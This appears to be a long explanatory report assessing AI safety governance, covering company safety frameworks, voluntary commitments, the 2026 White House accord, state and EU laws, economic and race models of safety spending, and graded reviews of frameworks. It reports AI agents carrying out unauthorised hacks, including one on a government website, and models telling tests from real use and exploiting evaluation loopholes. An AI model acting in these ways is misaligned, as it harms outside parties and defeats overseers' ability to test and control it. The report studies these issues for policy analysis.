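# Are governments and companies doing enough to mitigate AI risks? The evidence on current AI safety governance

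## Which measures exist, and what "enough" could mean

AI safety governance is the set of policies, promises and laws that companies and governments use to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them. Only in September 2023 did companies begin to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to keep, and governments have recently passed a few laws.

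People disagree sharply about whether these measures are enough. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using "enough" in different senses.

### The risks at issue

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Arguments about frontier models are mostly about a few of these risks.

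Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system. Developers worry that a model could guide someone with an undergraduate's knowledge through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out, through testing, that the models would give a novice meaningful help. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors, some with links to states, already use AI tools in real cyber operations.

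Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that do long tasks on their own) carried out a series of unauthorised hacks in 2026, including one that targeted an Australian government website. Such hacks fit the first half of the definition, and people fear that nobody will be able to stop more capable models that act this way.

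Other harms are already happening and don't depend on frontier capabilities. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Safety frameworks hardly address this kind of harm because most of them deal with catastrophes, so a company can have an excellent framework and still offer a product that is bad for children.

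### How a safety framework works

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

Most of the frameworks follow an if-then logic. The company names a threat, such as a novice with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would make that threat much worse. Staff then test how close the model comes to the threshold, usually before release and often during training as well. If the model reaches it, the company must put specified safeguards in place. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, isolation from outside systems, or protection of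 the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Someone at the company then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the release to go ahead. If they aren't, and the framework contains a pause commitment, the company must hold the model back or stop developing it until they are.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of threat. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a human once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, but for a "Critical" model it needs them during development. The difference matters because developers also use models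 inside the company, often before or without public release, which is called internal deployment.

An invented example shows the whole sequence. Suppose a company called Alder decides that a model crosses its threshold if novices using the model produce a workable plan for making a known pathogen at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine. Alder recruits 80 undergraduates and splits them into two equal groups. Six of the 40 with the search engine succeed, compared with 15 of the 40 with the model. That is two and a half times as many, so the model has crossed the threshold. Alder's framework now requires a filter that lets through no more than 1% of dangerous requests in an adversarial test. Testers send 500 such requests and 20 get through, which is 4%. Alder postpones the release, improves the filter and repeats the test. This time 4 of 500 get through, or 0.8%, and Alder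 releases the model.

Alder chose every number in that sequence, including the factor of two and the 1%. It also hired the testers and decided who counts as a novice. Real frameworks leave companies at least as much room to choose. For example, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools that were available in 2021, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely" enable a threat. On a natural reading, a new model that gives the same dangerous help as a rival's existing model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's.

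The frameworks also differ in which parts of the sequence they include. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development; Cohere's does neither. Only seven say the company intends to draw out the model's full capability in testing. A company that doesn't do this can stay under a threshold by testing badly. This step has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues report.

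The frameworks also differ in which threats they cover. Most include biological and cyber misuse. Naver and xAI list loss of control by name, and Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Meta and G42 list only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks.

METR's count can go out of date because companies can rewrite their frameworks at will. METR credited Anthropic with both kinds of halting condition, but Anthropic replaced that version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when adequate safeguards are missing.

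### What the companies have promised together

Three sets of joint promises matter most. Each has a government as its sponsor, and none is legally binding.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, according to AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

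The full text is in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
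- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- do research on societal risks, including bias, privacy and the protection of children
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The scope is narrower than the list suggests. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else on the market at the time. The text also contains no threshold and no commitment to pause. A company that tested a model, published alarming results and released it anyway would have kept its promise on testing. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same ground.

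The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, go considerably further. The original signatories included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each framework to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Companies are to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards are in place is below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

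These commitments are strongly worded, but the companies decide when they apply. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text. Each also judges its own residual risk. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed earlier commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevents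 them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any failures. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord gives more prominence than its predecessors to independent audits, in which a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's safety claims. The earlier texts included outside testers and evaluations, but no standing auditor with direct access to the board. The accord is weaker than the Seoul text in that none of its four layers is a threshold or a promise to hold a model back. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies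 sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open whether these steps should become law "over time".

The US government also has voluntary arrangements with AI companies. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described agreements that let CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, evaluate models before their release. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring note.

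### The main laws

Legislators have begun to turn parts of the frameworks into duties.

| Law | Dates |
|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force 1 January 2027 |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the starting date for New York. Illinois has also passed a law, which includes safety audits. The United States has no comparable federal statute. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), members of Congress were still circulating bills in December 2026 and had not agreed whether a federal law should override the state laws (preemption).

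### Five tests of "enough"

When the accord came out, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed it as "a significant positive step", in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", as MercoPress reported. Both can be right. Zuckerberg was comparing the accord with what the companies had promised before, and Weatherall was asking who sets the standard. At least five standards are in circulation:

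1. The promises test: do companies do what they have said they will do?
2. The industry test: does their practice match that of other industries whose products can kill many people, such as aviation or nuclear power?
3. The tolerance test: is the residual risk below a stated risk tolerance, the greatest residual risk that a company or a society has said it will accept?
4. The pace test: do safeguards improve as fast as the capabilities they have to contain?
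5. The cost-benefit test: would a further rule do more good than it costs?

The promises test is the easiest to apply, because anyone can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But vague promises are easy to keep. It is hard to say, for example, what would breach the accord's pledge of "robust" controls. A company that promises nothing also passes automatically.

For the tolerance test someone has to put a number on the risk, or at least a bound, and the invented company Alder shows how far the result can differ from that of the promises test. Alder kept every promise. It ran its test, acknowledged that the model had crossed the threshold, held back the release and met its own 1% standard. Now suppose that the public has settled on a tolerance of one chance in 10,000 per year that a given model leads to a biological attack. Suppose further that 20 people a year seriously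 want Alder's model to help with one, and that each of them tries 100 differently worded requests. With a filter that misses 0.8% of requests, and if the attempts are independent, each person's chance of getting at least one answer is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

so about 11 of the 20 get help. If one in 1,000 of those goes on to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the risk is about 1.1% a year, roughly 110 times the tolerance. Blocking each person for good after five requests would bring it down to about 0.08%, which is still eight times too high.

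The problem is that Alder's promise concerned the share of requests that get through, while the tolerance concerns attacks per year, and nothing in the framework connects the two. Critics would also find it hard to prove that a company fails this test, because the result depends partly on how many of the people who get help could complete the laboratory work, and testing the filter can't measure that. If only one in a million could, Alder would pass comfortably. Most real thresholds describe capabilities and give no probability of harm. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, concedes in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that risk management for AI still has "limited quantitative benchmarks".

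Executives sometimes offer probabilities in public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. But his guess covers the whole course of the technology, so it can't replace an estimate of the residual risk of one model with its safeguards on.

The industry test avoids this problem by comparing procedures, which people can observe without knowing the exact probability of an accident. An airliner needs a certificate from a public authority before it carries passengers, while a frontier model in the United States needs no equivalent certificate before release. The result depends on the comparison, though. Most software is sold without anyone's permission, so people who see AI as ordinary software will find the companies' current practice unusually careful.

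The pace test depends on the trend, so a company can pass it one year and fail it the next without changing anything. Capability has risen quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR uses a looser measure, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about one hour. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a warning that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. No comparable single measure exists for safeguards, so it is easier to show that capability is rising than that protection is falling behind.

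Legislators face the cost-benefit test because they vote on particular rules, not on whether the rules as a whole are adequate. They also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", since a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Suppose a proposed law would require Alder to have its filter audited by an outside firm, at a cost of $20 million a year. If the audit lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 1.1% to 1.0%, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the audit saves $100 million a year on average. If the true risk is a thousand times smaller, as it would be with the one-in-a-million figure for laboratory work, the audit saves only $100,000 a year, far less than it costs. Even when the audit saves five times its cost, Alder's model still carries about a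 hundred times the risk that the public said it would accept.

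## Theoretical arguments for and against relying on companies and existing law

Without a law, whether Alder would buy that audit depends on how much of the damage from an attack it expects to pay for. Most of the damage would fall on people with no connection to the company. If Alder expects lawsuits and lost customers to cost it a tenth of the damage, the audit saves the company only $10 million of the $100 million saved each year. That is half the price of the audit, so Alder won't buy it. If Alder expects to bear half the damage, the audit saves it $50 million and it will buy it. Much of the theory about AI governance is about how large that share is and how to raise it.

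### Three positions

People who find present measures insufficient usually point to companies' incentives. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2023 for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, that the AI race was "happening without a referee". A year later, in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, he and Blair Levin predicted a "race to the bottom" unless enforceable safety standards applied equally to everyone. They expected some companies to neglect safety for profit and the rest of society to suffer the consequences.

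In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher applies the argument to safety frameworks, where a company writes the rules and judges whether it has kept them. She cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework and wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic gave in. If he is right about the pressure, competition can distort how companies measure a model as well as whether they release it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such frameworks once they became inconvenient, because the investors behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate lower returns. Anthropic later withdrew its pause commitment, which fits the prediction.

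Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that he and his colleagues had recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. Those who hold this view do not share a single remedy. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, reject both self-regulation and strict approval before release.

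Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that developers and the firms that deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market forces will often give these firms enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They therefore expect email filters and browser protections to stop more fraud than a model's refusals. They call their general aim resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

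Narayanan and Kapoor defend ordinary policymaking as the right approach, but they concede that there has been too little of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They add that it has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both they and their opponents support.

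According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI want power over AI to be widely distributed so that more people can help build a "resilience ecosystem". They compare this with cars, which better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made safe enough for general use without stopping people from driving. The comparison supports regulation at least as well as it supports government restraint, since governments make traffic laws. Dean Ball, a policy writer, favours flexible law. According to Gallagher, he thinks California's SB 53 is right not to prescribe technical standards, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which are best.

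Others believe new rules already risk doing more harm than good. Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), objects to state laws in particular because AI products cross state borders, so a state that regulates them in effect legislates for people elsewhere. He thinks private governance in competitive markets can do better, with help from regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under flexible supervision. Other critics suspect that the largest laboratories want regulation because it would protect them from rivals.

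### Why a company stops spending too early

Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. A small model shows how it affects safety. Let $s$ be a company's spending on safety, and suppose that the chance of a disaster falls as spending rises:

$$p(s) = p_0 e^{-ks}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of disaster without any safety spending, and $k$ measures how well the money works. The disaster would do harm worth $H$, of which the company bears a share $f$. The company's expected cost is therefore $s + fHp(s)$. Each extra dollar of safety spending saves the company $kfHp(s)$ dollars, so it pays to go on until that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar. At that point the residual risk is

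$$p_{\text{company}} = \frac{1}{kfH}$$

Society as a whole bears all of the harm, so it would go on until

$$p_{\text{society}} = \frac{1}{kH}$$

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion, the initial risk $p_0$ is 10%, and $k$ is 0.5 per billion dollars, so that each additional billion spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by about 39%. A company that bears 30% of the harm would stop spending once the risk fell to 6.7%, while the best level for society would be 2%. The next table shows the results for different company shares.

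| Share of the harm that the company bears | Safety spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.2 billion | 2% |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | 4% |
| 30% | $0.8 billion | 6.7% |
| 20% or less | nothing | 10% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $k$ or $f$ for a frontier model. With other numbers, the company still spends too little as long as $f$ is below 1 and some safety spending is worthwhile for society. If it spends anything, it accepts $1/f$ times the risk that society would accept.

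The size of the gap depends on $f$ and $k$. With an $f$ of 0.9, the company would stop at 2.2%, which would hardly justify a new agency. The gap also disappears if safety spending has too little effect. With a $k$ of 0.1 or less, even society would spend nothing on safety and accept the 10% risk. Somebody who thinks companies are doing nearly enough can therefore accept the model and assume a high $f$ or a low $k$, because the algebra doesn't determine either value.

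### What a race adds

The company in that model has no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to $\mu$, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

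A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the teams don't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, because the enmity matters only if the AI works. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. Setting the gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$ equal to the loss $\varepsilon/n$ gives

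$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

and a probability of disaster of $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams produce a disaster half of the time and five teams 80% of the time. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, the danger vanishes.

The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well. This challenges the view that publicity improves safety in general, but the result concerns information about who is ahead, not published details of safeguards.

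The model depends on the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, that a team gains speed by giving up safety, and that no customer, court or regulator reacts to what the teams do. If customers prefer the safer product, a team that cuts safety may lose the race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to put into making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe destroys the stakes of all three. In the main scenario, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the best pace for the three together, the period would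 last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

Gan breaks the difference down by calculating how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by 0.0025, which only compensates for getting the payoff later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again compensates for the later payoff, 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 comes from the contest for leadership.

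Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the calibration illustrative, so the figure should not be read as an estimate. He also sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and the contest's large share follows mostly from that assumption. The result also assumes that safety research produces protective knowledge over time. If it produced none, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

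The model is more useful for comparing policies. If a regulator makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord lets each company set its own pace, so in this model it doesn't slow the race, although its audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. Complete openness would work better, because if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

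The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even bleaker, because the fear of coming second drives both sides to deploy early however large the catastrophe is. Both would suffer it, so its size cancels out when each side compares acting now with waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that the prize may be smaller than the racers think. If so, racing is against a side's own interest, and a credible sign of restraint from the opponent could be worth a lot.

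There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams likewise take more risk when each team knows only its own capability. Players in a stylised game don't have lawyers, shareholders or a product to protect, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of competitive pressure than of how boards respond to it.

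### Whether liability and reputation are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this theory. They also attribute past races to the bottom in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation to companies being able to leave the costs of poor safety to others. They argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear those costs. They differ from Wheeler mainly in the kind of rule they want. They would regulate the use of AI sector by sector and, apart from measures such as transparency requirements, leave model development unregulated.

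Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the market and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. They believe safety accounts for much of the difference in how these companies fared. But Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator could take away its licence, and frontier AI developers in the United States don't need an equivalent licence.

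They also offer social media as a counterexample, where market forces worked poorly and regulators were slow. People can see who is responsible for a car crash, but researchers still argue about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms that critics attribute to them. In the spending model, $f$ is high when victims can trace the harm to a product and low when they can't. Frontier risks probably include both kinds of harm. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, investigators may find logs that lead back to the developer. If someone uses several chatbots and a textbook to plan an attack, a court will struggle to determine how much each chatbot contributed.

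Existing law can raise $f$. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and that a company may be deceiving the public if it publicly commits to a safeguard and then doesn't provide it. Mehta thinks trust is the bigger incentive, because customers won't use products they consider unsafe. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on similarly general law, including a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices.

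The deception route is weak because it enforces only what a company has promised, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Penalties under the newer laws add little, at least in California, where SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, as Gallagher notes. That is 0.001% of the $100 billion harm in the example.

Even with perfect courts, liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once a potential disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one gives it no further reason for care. Suppose the law made a company with $30 billion in assets liable for everything. For a harm of $100 billion, $f$ would still be 30%, and the company would stop reducing risk at the 6.7% in the table. For a harm of $1 trillion, $f$ would drop to 3%. Society would now want a residual risk of 0.2%, but the company would still stop at 6.7% because it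 has the same $30 billion to lose.

A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for the $100 billion disaster in full, so liability might provide most of the protection needed against harms of that size. But the company could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company going out of business is "little consolation" if it might destroy civilisation in the process. They see the concentration of so much power in one company as the deeper problem and want to prevent it.

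Conscience and self-preservation can encourage caution where legal liability doesn't. Mehta says that many people at the companies worry about the risks, partly because they see models before the public does. A chief executive who would be among the victims of a disaster also has personal reasons for caution, apart from the company's finances. These motives have limits, though, because teams in the race model cut safety even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

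### Rules that come too early, and rules that large companies want

A government that sees the gap can still make things worse. Suppose a law requires the company in the spending model to spend $3.2 billion, the ideal amount for society, on a particular method that turns out to be a fifth as effective as the best one. This lowers the risk from 10% to 7.2%. The company then adds better measures of its own, but stops when the risk reaches 6.7%, the same level it would have reached without the law. The law therefore adds about $2.6 billion in net costs without reducing the final risk.

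The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes the practical argument that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. The history of encryption serves as a warning, because the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

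Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from such cases that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies for what their customers do, and bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification, while licensing models needs much more. They also doubt that restrictions would stay effective, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. If controls gain a few months, they think governments should use the time to build defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for hospitals and power grids.

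Their argument is strongest against limits on who may have a capability. It is weaker against rules on how a developer contains its own agents, because the developer is then directly responsible for any harm, with no malicious customer in between. A law is also less likely to lock in a bad method if it sets the required result and leaves the method open. For example, it could limit residual risk to 2%, but someone would have to be able to measure that risk.

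The other worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it should restrain. A rule that costs each company $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% from one that earns $500 million. OpenAI itself told California's governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not. In August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this change could create a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

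The timing of the American laboratories' calls for slower development invites suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* points out that cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were catching up with the laboratories at the time. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warns against a "safety cartel", but he and Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine. AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress later turns the White House accord into law, the signatories will have written rules that they already meet and their smaller rivals don't.

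It helps to look at whom a rule covers, because the motives behind it don't determine whether it reduces risk. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the start-ups in OpenAI's 2025 letter. The law would protect large companies from competition more if legislators lowered that threshold or if large customers began to demand the same paperwork from everyone. The capture argument can also support regulation. Von Thun uses it in favour of the European Union's AI Act, because under the Act public authorities, and not only the laboratories, decide what is acceptable.

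It also conflicts with the race models. In Gan's main scenario, having two laboratories instead of three lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, so a barrier that kept the third one out would appear to improve safety. Neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues count the political and economic harms of concentration, which concern critics of regulatory capture most.

### Licensed private regulators as a middle way

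Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed a middle way between government rules and self-regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules quickly, and that industry bodies with that skill lack a democratic mandate for decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation.

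In this proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum frequency of fraudulent transactions. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and requires companies to hire one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It could also build new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. The regulators are supposed to innovate because they compete for clients, and government audits are supposed to keep them honest.

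Companies that can choose their private regulator may choose the most lenient one. In the formal model of such a market in *Both eyes open* (2023), the effect on safety depends on what regulators earn money for, and incentives for vigilance give better results. *Both eyes open* also raises the question of whether start-up regulators could avoid buyouts by AI companies. The pressure to be lenient is likely to be stronger for regulators of frontier models than for regulators of banks, because there are only a few frontier developers and a private regulator that loses one client may lose a third of its income.

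It is also harder to measure how well a regulator prevents AI-enabled pandemics than how well it prevents fraud. Fraud happens every day, so a government can count it before and after it licenses a regulator. For pandemics, it would have to rely on substitutes, such as how often testers get past a filter. As Alder's filter showed, such a figure can be only loosely related to the risk of an attack.

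*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by an authorised private body get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. In Ball's shorter version, Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, the private body audits each developer once a year. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the proposal, a developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly or deceitfully, and the government can revoke a negligent private body's licence. The Dispatch reported that California considered a similar bill, SB 813.

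Ball's bargain gives up some liability in exchange for a standard. In the spending model, if the protection lowers the company's share of the harm from 30% to 10%, the company has no reason of its own to spend anything on safety, so it spends exactly what the certificate requires. The risk falls to 2% if the certificate requires $3.2 billion of effective safety work, but if it requires only $500 million, the risk is 7.8%, which is higher than the 6.7% that liability alone would have produced.

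## Graded reviews of company frameworks and practices

Ball's scheme would work only if the private bodies could tell a good safety framework from a poor one. Two non-profit organisations have tried to do this in public. SaferAI, a risk-management research group, scores companies' written frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, grades companies on a much wider range of conduct in its AI Safety Index.

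### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework. METR had described what the frameworks contain, while the SaferAI team marked them. It drew up 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions:

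- risk identification: how a company finds dangers and works out how each could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and which measurable thresholds follow from that
- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits

A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if the coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. A company's result in each dimension is a weighted average, and the four dimensions count equally towards the total.

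| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
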